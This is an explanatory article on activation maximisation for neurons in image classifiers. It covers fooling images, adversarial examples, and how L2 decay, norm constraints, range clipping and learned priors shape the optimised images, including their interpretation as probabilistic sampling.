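# Clipping, L2 regularisation and learned priors in optimising images for neurons

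## Why does an image optimised for a neuron look like noise?

Activation maximisation is a way to find out what a single neuron in a trained neural network responds to. A researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, starts from an image of random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until the neuron responds strongly. The final image roughly shows what the neuron detects. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method under this name, and many later papers call it feature visualisation. Without restrictions on the image, the method mostly produces static and odd textures that nobody can interpret, so much of the later work is about how to restrict the search.

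The networks studied are mostly image classifiers. Such a network receives an image x as a list of numbers, three colour values per pixel, and passes it through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, written a(x) because, with the weights fixed, it depends only on the image. In the last layer, each class (such as "lawn mower" or "bell pepper") has its own neuron, and a final step called the softmax converts those activations into probabilities, which researchers call the network's confidence. Neurons in the middle layers have no labels. The target network is the network that contains the neuron under study.

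The gradient, ∂a/∂x, has one number for each colour value in the image, giving how much a(x) would change if that value alone rose slightly. Backpropagation computes these numbers, and training uses the same method to adjust the weights. Gradient ascent on the input keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly changes the image by a small step along the gradient.

### Why researchers build images as well as searching for them

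Instead of optimising an image, researchers sometimes run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that excite the neuron most. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that this leaves open how many photographs to keep and what the chosen ones have in common. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron that fires for a picture of a lawn mower on grass. You can't tell from the photograph whether the neuron is responding to the mower or the grass. If an image built from scratch to excite the neuron also contains grass, that is better evidence that the grass contributes. The paper adds that the researcher may not know what data the network learned from, and that even a big collection will lack many of the images that would excite the neuron.

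Synthesised images have revealed examples of this. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images for "dumbbell" that showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without an arm. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image) that responds most to dog faces but also to flowers. The nine photographs that activated it most contained no flowers, but the synthesised images partly showed them.

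Variety remains one clear advantage of photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) note in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation generally gives a single extreme example, whereas a dataset shows many kinds of input and many strengths of response.

### What the unrestricted search finds

With no restriction, the problem is to find

x* = arg max a(x)

over every possible list of pixel values, and gradient ascent attempts it with the update

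x(t+1) = x(t) + ε2 · ∂a/∂x(t)

where ε2 is the step weight on the neuron, chosen by trial. (Two more step weights appear later, ε1 on the prior and ε3 on random noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, number the first two the other way round.)

The problem appears even in a neuron with no nonlinearity, whose activation is a weighted sum, a(x) = w·x. The gradient is w at every x, so each step adds the same pattern and the activation grows without limit. Erhan and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of x. The number of pixels also matters, because small changes add up. A 227 by 227 image in three colours has 154,587 values. Changing each by one level out of 255, in the direction that raises the activation, is barely visible, but if the weights are similar in size, it raises the activation about as much as moving 600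 values across their whole range. Real networks are not linear, but they behave linearly over short distances. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes much of the problem to this local linearity in a high-dimensional space.

Yosinski and colleagues call the typical results "hacks". Some images contain a few extreme pixel values that dominate the rest. Others fill up with high-frequency patterns, in which brightness or colour alternates over a few pixels, as in television static or a fine checkerboard. A third sort repeats a recognisable fragment without assembling a whole object. For example, the image for "bell pepper" may have pieces of shiny green skin scattered across the frame. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the scattering. The network may have learned only local clues, or adding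 another fragment may be easier than coordinating distant pixels during the search.

According to Olah and colleagues, a long enough optimisation run tends to show some of what the neuron really detects, but high-frequency patterns still dominate the image, even after careful tuning of the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the same noisy artefacts in newer networks when the optimisation works directly on pixels.

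### Fooling images and adversarial examples

A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. An adversarial example, by contrast, begins as a real photograph. In the standard case, someone alters a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and the network's label changes to "ostrich". A fooling image usually begins as noise or a blank canvas and never comes to resemble a photograph of anything. It is off-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data.

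The best-known fooling images come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which mostly used artificial evolution instead of gradients. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class. In each round, it mutated a randomly chosen stored image, ran the result through the network, and replaced the stored image for any class where the new one scored higher. The target networks were LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with an error rate under 1%, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

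Nguyen and colleagues ran the evolution with two encodings. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start random and mutate independently. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network, a small evolving network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Because this network is built from functions such as sines and Gaussians, its images tend to be symmetric and repetitive. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped it would produce recognisable pictures, since people had produced some by steering the same encoding by hand.

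On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it passed 99% for 45 classes. The pattern-producing encoding reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's confidence on real photographs. Many of its images contain a distinctive detail of the class, often repeated, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Removing some of the repeats lowered confidence a little in many cases, so the copies were adding to the score.

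Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment and found that the low figure for the direct encoding mostly reflects a short search rather than AlexNet's resistance to plain noise. They got close to the original numbers with the original settings, then allowed about 50,000 trial images per class, up from 8,000 for the direct encoding and 2,000 for the pattern-producing one. They also tested two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

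| Median confidence, from Gupta and colleagues | Direct, original budget | Direct, larger budget | Pattern-producing, original budget | Pattern-producing, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 90.81% | 99.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 51.62% | 81.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 79.48% | 92.41% |

Gradient ascent also finds such images. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class probability until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting pictures were unrecognisable.

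"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" (2014) offers as its leading explanation that a classifier learns only p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Training only requires the classifier to separate the classes on real photographs. The region of image space it labels "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, so a search for high confidence can end up far from any such photograph. A model that also represented p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount an answer where p(x) is low. The paper could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. The explanation does fit a result from Goodfellow and colleagues that involved no search. Given Gaussian noise, one naively trained network made a false identification 98.35% of the time, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. Softmax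 regression made false identifications 59.8% of the time, so the errors do not require hidden layers, which it lacks.

### Why the noise is so fine-grained

An oversized class region explains why unnatural solutions exist, but not why gradient ascent drifts towards high frequencies. Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative answer that starts with the network's first layer. Many neurons there act as edge filters, some tuned to broad, gradual edges and others to fine stripes. They averaged the filters' activations over the ImageNet validation set and over four separately trained networks. The five filters with the lowest frequencies averaged 90 and the five with the highest averaged 5.4, a factor of about 17. The gap probably arises because natural images have much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones.

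Suppose a neuron in the second layer depends on both low-frequency and high-frequency information. For the weak high-frequency signal to count as much as the strong low-frequency one, its weight has to be larger, by a factor of 17 in the idealised case. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights on the way down to the pixels, so the high-frequency filters receive a larger gradient and the image changes mostly in fine detail.

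The first step of this argument is well supported. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) also reports much larger responses from low-frequency filters. However, the larger second-layer weights are an inference, and Yosinski and colleagues say the idea needs more study. The idea also assumes that a filter's average fairly summarises how the filter behaves.

Later work suggests that the network's architecture is a second cause. Many networks shrink the image between layers, by max-pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small patch) or by striding (applying a filter only at every second position, for example). Olah and colleagues observed that both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the frequencies in the gradient of a ResNet-50 layer by layer and found a jump at each max-pooling step.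 An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the effect. An untrained network has not learned any weights to compensate for faint filters, so the 2015 hypothesis can explain at most part of the noise.

Neither cause applies to the evolved images, which were made without a gradient. Fixing only the gradient would steer the search away from some bad solutions, but all of them would still exist.

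### Restricting the search

The remedy is to make the search favour some inputs over others before the neuron's response is counted. Whatever does this is a prior, written p(x) when it concerns images. Researchers build one into the search in either of two forms. The first subtracts a penalty R(x), a number that grows as the image becomes less acceptable:

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε2 · ∂a/∂x(t) − ε1 · ∂R/∂x(t)

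R might measure how much neighbouring pixels differ, for instance. The second form drops the penalty and applies an operator r at every step, a rule that takes in an image and returns a slightly more acceptable version of it, such as a faintly blurred copy:

x(t+1) = r(x(t)) + ε2 · ∂a/∂x(t)

Yosinski and colleagues take the gradient step first and then apply r to the result. The operator form is more general. Any differentiable penalty can be rewritten as an operator by setting r(x) = x − ε1 · ∂R/∂x, but not every operator can be derived from such a penalty. An operator may be discontinuous, such as one that sets the weakest pixels to exactly zero, and then it has no derivative at the threshold. Even a smooth operator may match no penalty. If a correction comes from a smooth R, the influence of pixel i on the correction to pixel j must equal the influence of j on i, and shifting the whole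 image one pixel to the left breaks that symmetry. Without an R, there may be no single quantity that the finished image maximises.

Priors can be designed by hand or learned. A hand-designed prior is a rule that a person writes down, such as keeping pixel values small, keeping them within a range or blurring the image. Such rules are still in everyday use. *SALVE* (2025) combines two penalties with random image transformations to visualise features that a second network has extracted from the target network. A learned prior comes from training a model on real images, or on the compressed codes from which another network generates images. A prior over codes is written p(h), where h is the code. Hand-designed rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that they may introduce biases from outside the network.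 Learned priors give the most lifelike pictures, but Olah and colleagues caution that it can be unclear which parts of the picture came from the target network and which from the prior.

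## What do an L2 penalty, a norm constraint and clipping do to the pixels?

The simplest hand-designed priors limit how large the pixel values get. A researcher can fix the image's norm, penalise a large norm, or clip each pixel to an allowed range.

The effect of all these rules depends on which picture x = 0 represents. Researchers usually subtract the average training image from a picture before feeding it to the classifier, so x = 0 is that average, a nearly uniform grey, and a small x is a picture with little contrast. If they used raw values from 0 for black to 255 for white, the same rules would pull the picture towards black.

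### Fixing the length

The length, or norm, of an image is ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …), with one term for every colour value. Erhan and colleagues looked for

x* = arg max a(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ρ is the average length of the examples in the dataset. They drew each starting pixel at random between 0 and 1, took a step along the gradient, and then multiplied the whole image by ρ/‖x‖ to bring its length back to ρ. They repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising. As the activation they used the neuron's total input, before its nonlinear function.

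Rescaling the image to length ρ multiplies every pixel by the same number, which changes the contrast but not the pattern. Over many steps, however, rescaling removes whatever the gradient does not keep adding. For a linear neuron, each step adds the same pattern w and each rescaling shrinks the starting noise, until only w is left. The constraint does not limit pixels individually, so a single pixel could in principle hold the whole length ρ while the rest stayed at zero.

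### Charging for length

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λ‖x‖²]

A larger λ penalises a given contrast more heavily. They started from x = 0 and added the average training image back at the end. For a(x) they used the class neuron's raw activation rather than the softmax probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the activations of the other classes. When they tried the probability, the classes stood out less clearly in the images.

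The gradient of λ‖x‖² is 2λx. Putting that into the update with a penalty gives

x(t+1) = (1 − θ) · x(t) + ε2 · ∂a/∂x(t), with θ = 2 · ε1 · λ

The penalty therefore shrinks the image by a small fraction at every step, which is why it is also called L2 decay. If ε1 and ε2 are equal, each step follows the exact gradient of a(x) − λ‖x‖². Yosinski and colleagues write the decay directly as an operator, r(x) = (1 − θ)x. For a linear neuron, applying it after the gradient step instead of before changes only the final contrast.

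Decay multiplies the image by (1 − θ) at each update, so a gradient step taken k updates ago contributes only (1 − θ)^k of its original amount to the current image. With θ = 0.01, a contribution halves in about 69 updates, and with θ = 0.3 in about two. Changes that recur at every step therefore build up, while one-off changes and the initial noise fade.

The L2 penalty squares each pixel value, so it penalises large values disproportionately. Suppose ten pixels have the same weight. Setting all ten to 1 raises the activation as much as setting one of them to 10, but the penalty is 10λ in the first case and 100λ in the second. Yosinski and colleagues use the penalty because it tends to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. *SALVE* uses the same penalty, λ‖x‖², as one of its two. The L2 penalty also follows from assuming a Gaussian distribution over images.

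### Cutting values off at a limit

Range clipping limits each colour value separately to an interval [−b, b]. Values above b become b, values below −b become −b, and the rest stay the same. The allowed images form a box in the space of all images, which has one dimension for every colour value. Clipping moves an image outside the box to the nearest point in it, an operation called projection. The search alternates ordinary gradient steps with clipping. Unlike the L2 penalty, clipping has no effect on images inside the box.

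*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) uses a penalty as a soft limit on pixel values. The paper reconstructs photographs from a network's activations instead of exciting a single neuron, but the prior works the same way in both tasks. The penalty is the α-norm, the sum of |xᵢ|^α over all values, with α = 6. A value at half the intended limit B is therefore penalised 1/64 as much as a value at B, and a value at twice B is penalised 64 times as much, so the penalty is nearly flat within ±B and very steep beyond it. Mahendran and Vedaldi set its weight so that an image with most of its pixels near B would have a total penalty of about 1, which matched the scale of their reconstruction error. For most networks of the time they suggest B = 128, half the range of an ordinary 8-bit image.

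The soft penalty alone lets some values go past the limit. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, therefore combined it with a hard one and used the combination for activation maximisation too. Their bounded-range term is

R(x) = (1 / (N · B^α)) · Σ ‖x_p‖^α

where N is the number of pixels and ‖x_p‖ is the length of pixel p's three colour values taken together. If any pixel's length exceeds a second limit, B₊, the penalty is infinite, and the algorithm enforces this by projecting the image back into the allowed range after every step. They used α = 6, B = 80 and B₊ = 160. Measuring the three colours together removes a slight colour bias that the earlier version might have had.

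Mahendran and Vedaldi found that with the hard limit alone, without the soft term, pixels tended to saturate, meaning that they ended up at the limit.

The reason for limiting an image's contrast depends on the network. In networks with normalisation layers, which rescale activations relative to one another, multiplying the image by a constant doesn't change the output, so the objective doesn't determine the image's contrast. Without such layers, more contrast produces more activation, so the optimisation keeps increasing it.

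Later work also limits the range of values other than pixels. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture. They optimised the compressed values, z, which mostly lie between −3 and 3 in training. Values outside that interval produce oversaturated, overexposed pictures. Their penalty averages (|z| − 3)² over all the values, counting those inside the interval as zero. Applied lightly, it improved the images, judging by the researchers' own inspection. They still found that they needed a plausible starting picture, because without one the search collapsed into high-frequency noise on every feature they used for tuning.

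### Zeroing the weakest pixels

Yosinski and colleagues also use the word "clipping", but for setting the weakest pixels to exactly zero, which has almost the opposite effect. They do this to remove the background that remains after decay and blurring. Those two operations leave an image with fairly small, smooth values that are nonzero everywhere, because the gradient is rarely exactly zero. Even pixels far from the main object keep changing in ways that slightly increase the activation.

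If three pixels have the values 0.05, −0.4 and 3, range clipping to [−1, 1] gives 0.05, −0.4 and 1, changing only the strongest pixel. Zeroing the weakest third instead gives 0, −0.4 and 3, which doesn't limit how large the strongest pixel can become.

They tried two definitions of a "weak" pixel. The first zeroes every pixel whose norm over its red, green and blue values falls below a chosen percentile. The second uses the pixel's contribution to the activation, which is how much a(x) would change if that pixel alone became zero. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the network for each of the 51,529 pixels in a 227 by 227 image, so they estimated it from one gradient. For each pixel, they multiplied each colour value by its derivative, added the three products and ignored the sign. A pixel that lowers the activation a lot is therefore kept, and gradient ascent is left to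 correct it.

### A linear neuron with two pixels

A linear neuron, a(x) = w·x, is simple enough to solve exactly under each rule.

Under the L2 penalty, the objective w·x − λ‖x‖² is highest where its gradient, w − 2λx, is zero, which gives x = w/(2λ).

With the length fixed at ρ, w·x is greatest when x points in the same direction as w, so the optimum is x = ρw/‖w‖. Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016), in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, point out that the result with ρ = 1 holds for any neuron in a network's first layer whose activation function, even if nonlinear, always increases with its input. The L2 penalty and the fixed length give the same image except for contrast, and the contrast also matches when λ = ‖w‖/(2ρ).

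When pixels are clipped to [−b, b], every pixel with a non-zero weight ends up at one of the limits, however small that weight is. Each pixel adds wᵢxᵢ to the activation independently of the others, so the best choice is b where the weight is positive and −b where it is negative, which gives x = b · sign(w). Mahendran and Vedaldi observed this saturation.

Suppose the image has two pixels, p₁ and p₂. Its low-frequency part is (p₁ + p₂)/√2, which is large when the pixels are alike, and its high-frequency part is (p₁ − p₂)/√2, which is large when they differ. If the neuron has weight 1 on the low-frequency part and 3 on the high-frequency part, then its weight vector on the pixels, w, is (4/√2, −2/√2), or about (2.83, −1.41).

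| Rule | Optimum | Two-pixel image | High to low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | w/(2λ) | (2.83, −1.41)/(2λ) | 3 to 1 |
| Fixed norm | ρw/‖w‖ | ρ · (0.89, −0.45) | 3 to 1 |
| α-norm penalty, α = 6 | each pixel in proportion to the fifth root of its weight | proportional to (1.15, −1) | about 14 to 1 |
| Clipping to [−b, b] | b · sign(w) | (b, −b) | high only |

Changing λ makes the picture fainter or stronger but leaves the ratio at 3 to 1. Increasing the penalty therefore makes an unwanted high-frequency pattern fainter but never removes it.

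Clipping removes the low-frequency part altogether, even though the neuron has a positive weight on it. Starting from zero, both pixels grow in proportion to their weights until p₁ reaches b. The image is then (b, −b/2), and its high-frequency part is still three times its low-frequency part. After that only p₂ can change, so the image moves to (b, −b), where the low-frequency part is zero. Stopping the search early therefore gives a different pattern from letting it finish. The α-norm constraint gives an image between those produced by the L2 penalty and clipping, because it compresses differences between weights. With α = 6, a pixel with 32 times the weight of another ends up only twice as strong.

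With two pixels, clipping exaggerates whichever part dominates, so it doesn't inherently favour high frequencies. If the neuron had weight 3 on the low-frequency part and 1 on the high-frequency part, clipping would give (b, b), which is purely low-frequency. In real networks, however, the gradient tends to favour fine detail.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a real example of the clipped optimum. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a logistic regression, a linear model with a single output, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. When every pixel may move by the same limited amount, the pattern sign(w) changes the model's output the most. Moving each pixel by a quarter of its range against the correct answer raised the error rate to 99%. A person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

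Shuffling the pixels of a photograph until it looks like static doesn't change its L2 norm, its largest pixel value or the sum of its pixels' sixth powers. A fixed norm, an L2 penalty, an α-norm and a box therefore treat the photograph and the static alike, whatever the weights. The L2 penalty also treats low and high frequencies equally, because ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared norms of the low-frequency and high-frequency parts. These rules limit the size of the pixel values but don't favour natural patterns. Favouring them requires a rule that compares neighbouring pixels, such as blurring, or a model that has learned what images look like.

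### From one linear neuron to a deep network

Paria and colleagues note that the nonlinear functions make it difficult to find a formula like w/‖w‖ for neurons in higher layers. Part of the result survives all the same. Wherever a search under the L2 penalty comes to rest, the slope of the objective is zero, so

x = (1/(2λ)) · ∂a/∂x

with the gradient measured at x itself. The finished image is a scaled copy of its own gradient, in a deep network as much as in a linear one. If the gradient there is full of high-frequency patterns, so is the picture. A fixed norm leads to the same condition with a different scale. Under clipping, any pixel whose derivative is not zero at the end must be sitting at one of the limits.

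For a linear neuron, the gradient is the same for every image, so the weight of the L2 penalty, λ, sets only the contrast. In a deep network, an image with less contrast may activate different neurons and have a different gradient, so changing λ can also change the pattern.

How much λ affects anything besides contrast depends on the biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs and set negative ones to zero, removing every bias would make the activation exactly proportional to contrast, and λ would again affect only contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted in 2014 that networks are largely insensitive to the scale of the image, except in the first few layers, where the biases suit the usual range of pixel values. This suggests that the linear account is a fair first approximation, with exceptions that matter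 in practice.

Goodfellow and his co-authors provide some evidence that the approximation holds over short distances. They changed MNIST test digits by a single step along the sign of the gradient, which would be the worst possible change if the network were linear. A network with several nonlinear layers then misclassified 89.4% of them. A full run of activation maximisation changes the image much more than one such step, so the result is better evidence for the linear account of each update than for a prediction of the final image.

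### Digits, patches and a deep belief network

Erhan and colleagues tested the fixed-norm rule on 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, from an enlarged version of MNIST with 2.5 million examples, and on 12 by 12 patches of natural photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts per neuron and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern with nearly the same activation, which surprised them because a third-layer neuron's activation need not have a single peak. They also tested each optimised pattern on the other neurons, and the patterns mostly excited the neurons they were made for. On 20 by 20 patches, the search no longer converged on a single pattern.

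They also tried keeping the MNIST pixels in [0, 1], the range of the actual digits, and report that this "produced worse results". They add that such a limit may be unnecessary, since the aim is to find a filter, a map of what the neuron adds and subtracts, and a filter need not be a valid image. The linear case suggests why the limit might hurt. A negative weight means that ink at that spot lowers the neuron's output. With values confined to [0, 1], the search can show this only as 0, the same value as for a spot that has no influence. It also sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1, so the image doesn't show how large the weights are. The finding is reported in one sentence of a footnote, with no images or numbers, and concerns small greyscale digits.

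Erhan and colleagues also compared the optimised images with samples from a deep belief network, a stack of layers trained without labels to represent the probability of its inputs. They fixed one hidden neuron at 1 and drew samples from the network in that state. The samples looked like digits, and their average almost always resembled either one digit or two digits laid over each other. The optimised images for the same neurons looked more like sharp parts of a digit.

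Bayes' rule accounts for the difference:

p(neuron on | x) = p(x | neuron on) · p(neuron on) / p(x)

Sampling draws from p(x | neuron on), so it favours images that are common when the neuron is active. Activation maximisation looks for the x that maximises p(neuron on | x). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x | neuron on) / p(x), and the division by p(x) favours images that are rare in general. Erhan and colleagues use the same rule to show that the two methods agree when p(x | neuron on) is concentrated tightly around one image. They had no objective measure for comparing the pictures, but by eye they preferred the optimised ones. They suggest that the parts of digits in the optimised pictures may describe the single neuron more accurately, since a whole sampled digit also reflects the other neurons that helped produce it.

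### Confidence with and without decay

Simonyan and colleagues produced pictures with recognisable parts of the class, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but reported no confidence values. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether such pictures were also fooling images, so they repeated the experiment on AlexNet with some changes. Mainly, they maximised the softmax probability, which Simonyan and colleagues had avoided doing.

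Their unrestricted search had reached 99.99% confidence. In a second run, they added decay with θ = 0.01, which made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence only to 98.591%. Most of that drop probably comes from the softmax. The derivative of the probability P with respect to the class neuron's activation is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at 50% confidence and about 0.014 at 98.591%. The neuron's push on the pixels therefore weakens as confidence approaches 100%, while decay continues at the same rate, so the search settles slightly below 100%.

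The network's confidence on the images remained far from its confidence on typical photographs. Its median confidence was 60.3% on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

In a third run they cut decay to 0.001, added a slight blur after every step and zeroed the weakest 20% of pixels. The zeroing made the images somewhat sparser. Because all three settings changed at once, it is unclear from this run which made a difference.

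In a fourth run, with a smaller gradient step and slightly more blur, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer. A smaller step makes the decay stronger relative to the gradient, even when θ stays the same. On a linear neuron, the update above converges to x = ε2 · w/θ, so halving ε2 halves the contrast, just as doubling θ would.

These runs suggest that decay can make an image more recognisable, which you would not expect from the linear example. A plausible reason is that decay shrinks the contributions of earlier steps. In a deep network the gradient changes from step to step, so decay favours pixel changes that recur across steps. The comparison rests on about 20 classes, judged by eye, and different random starting noise gave visibly different images of the same class.

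### Three hundred random settings

Yosinski and colleagues first tested decay, blur and the two kinds of zeroing one at a time, increasing each from zero to a high strength. Each helped somewhat, but combining them worked better. To find good combinations, they generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked through the results, and picked four that complemented one another.

| Decay θ per step | Blur width | Blur applied | Zeroed by norm | Zeroed by contribution |
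|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | every 4 steps | weakest 50% | none |
| 0.3 | none | never | weakest 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | every 4 steps | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | every 4 steps | none | weakest 90% |

Two of the four settings have no decay. Yosinski and colleagues considered the third the best single choice and used it for most of their published images. Its decay is so weak that a thousand steps would remove less than 10% of an old contribution, so nearly all the regularisation comes from blur. The only setting with strong decay is also the only one without blur, and they describe its images as showing high-frequency patterns. The linear example predicts such patterns when a limit on size is the main restriction.

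The selection doesn't prove that decay is useless, because Yosinski and colleagues chose the four combinations by eye to get different styles and gave no scores for the other 296.

They found that decay can be too strong. The optimisation failed at the high end of the range, whereas too much zeroing only made the images harder to interpret. A linear neuron could not fail like this, because heavier decay would still leave a faint copy of the right pattern. In a deep network, the biases can act as thresholds, so a neuron in a higher layer does not respond until the image has enough contrast. If decay removes each change before the next ones can build on it, the image stays close to the average picture, and the search probably never reaches images that make the neuron respond.

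## In what sense is L2 decay a prior?

The update for L2 decay also follows from assuming that images come from a Gaussian distribution. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) extended this interpretation to most of the earlier methods. The derivation is correct, but a Gaussian describes photographs poorly, which helps explain why decay alone leaves so much high-frequency noise.

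### From a penalty to a probability

Let y be the label that goes with the chosen neuron, such as "volcano". The probability of an image and a label together splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The target network supplies p(y|x), and p(x) is the prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whose gradient is

∂log p(x, y)/∂x = ∂log p(x)/∂x + ∂log p(y|x)/∂x

With y fixed, p(x, y) is proportional to p(x|y), the probability of the image given the label, so following this gradient also increases p(x|y). Including p(x) therefore removes the preference for rare images that comes from maximising p(y|x) alone.

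Now suppose that every colour value is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Statisticians call this an isotropic Gaussian, because it has the same spread in every direction. Its logarithm is

log p(x) = −‖x‖²/(2σ²) + constant

and the gradient of that is −x/σ². With the step weights ε1 on the prior and ε2 on the neuron, the update becomes

x(t+1) = (1 − θ) · x(t) + ε2 · ∂log p(y|x(t))/∂x(t), with θ = ε1/σ²

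This is L2 decay with log p(y|x) in place of the raw activation. The penalty λ‖x‖² matches the Gaussian when λ = 1/(2σ²), so a heavier penalty means a narrower Gaussian. The derivation does not require σ to match the spread of real pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues, for instance, chose the strength of decay by how the pictures looked.

Other penalties translate in the same way. A penalty R(x) corresponds to a density proportional to exp(−R(x)), as long as that function has a finite total over all images. The α-norm penalty with α = 6 gives a density with a flatter top and steeper sides than a Gaussian. Raising α further brings the density closer to a box, which is the density behind range clipping:

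p(x) = 1/(2b)^d if every value lies in [−b, b], and 0 otherwise

where d is the number of colour values. Inside the box log p(x) is constant, so its gradient is zero and only the neuron moves the image. Outside, log p(x) is minus infinity, and projection stops the search from staying there.

*Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec, 2015) gives this reading some mathematical support. It proves that random steps followed by projection sample from a density confined to a convex region, such as a box. The proof requires the log density to be concave, which a deep network's output generally isn't. For the uniform density, the bound on the number of steps grows roughly as the seventh power of the dimension. A 227 by 227 colour image has 154,587 values, and the seventh power of that is about 2 × 10³⁶, so the theorem shows that the method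 works in principle but gives no practical running time.

Having no prior corresponds to a flat density, under which every image is equally probable. No such density exists if pixel values can be any size, because a positive constant over an infinite space cannot integrate to 1. This doesn't affect the update, which uses only the gradient of the prior's logarithm, and that gradient is zero everywhere for a constant.

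### A sampler with three weights

Nguyen and colleagues start from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by moving through it step by step. The simplest version, Metropolis–Hastings, adds random noise to the current image and compares the new image's probability with the old one's. It always accepts a more probable image, and accepts a less probable one with a chance equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. This is slow because the steps go in random directions, and it requires the value of p(x), which is often impossible to compute.

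The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm uses the gradient to direct the steps:

x(t+1) = x(t) + (s²/2) · ∂log p(x(t))/∂x(t) + N(0, s²)

Here N(0, s²) is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The algorithm still tests each step, but the test accepts almost everything when s is small, so Nguyen and colleagues leave it out. They then apply the update to p(x|y) and give each term its own weight:

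x(t+1) = x(t) + ε1 · ∂log p(x(t))/∂x(t) + ε2 · ∂log p(y|x(t))/∂x(t) + N(0, ε3²)

The ε1 term moves the image towards a generic image of any class, the ε2 term moves it towards the chosen class, and the ε3 term adds variety. Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of the weights. The table gives these settings in both the 2016 order and the swapped order of the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues.

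| Method | p(x) | 2016 order: prior, neuron, noise | 2019 order: neuron, prior, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | Flat | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| L2 decay | Gaussian centred at 0 | (λ, 1, 0) | (1, λ, 0) |
| Range clipping | Uniform on a box | (0, 1, 0), then projection | (1, 0, 0), then projection |
| Langevin step | Any smooth density | (s²/2, s²/2, s) | (s²/2, s²/2, s) |

In the table, λ is the fraction θ by which decay shrinks the image, because Nguyen and colleagues absorb the factor 1/σ² into the first weight. This λ is not the λ in the penalty λ‖x‖².

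Setting the weights separately changes the distribution that the process samples from. For small steps, the process settles into a density proportional to

[p(x)^ε1 · p(y|x)^ε2]^(2/ε3²)

The Langevin weights in the last row make this equal to p(x) · p(y|x). Changing the ratio of ε1 to ε2 does little harm to a Gaussian prior, since a Gaussian raised to a power is another Gaussian with a different width. Lowering ε3 concentrates the density around its peaks, and when ε3 is zero the process only moves uphill in density. L2 decay with weights (λ, 1, 0) is therefore a search for the most probable image, and repeated runs differ only because of their starting points.

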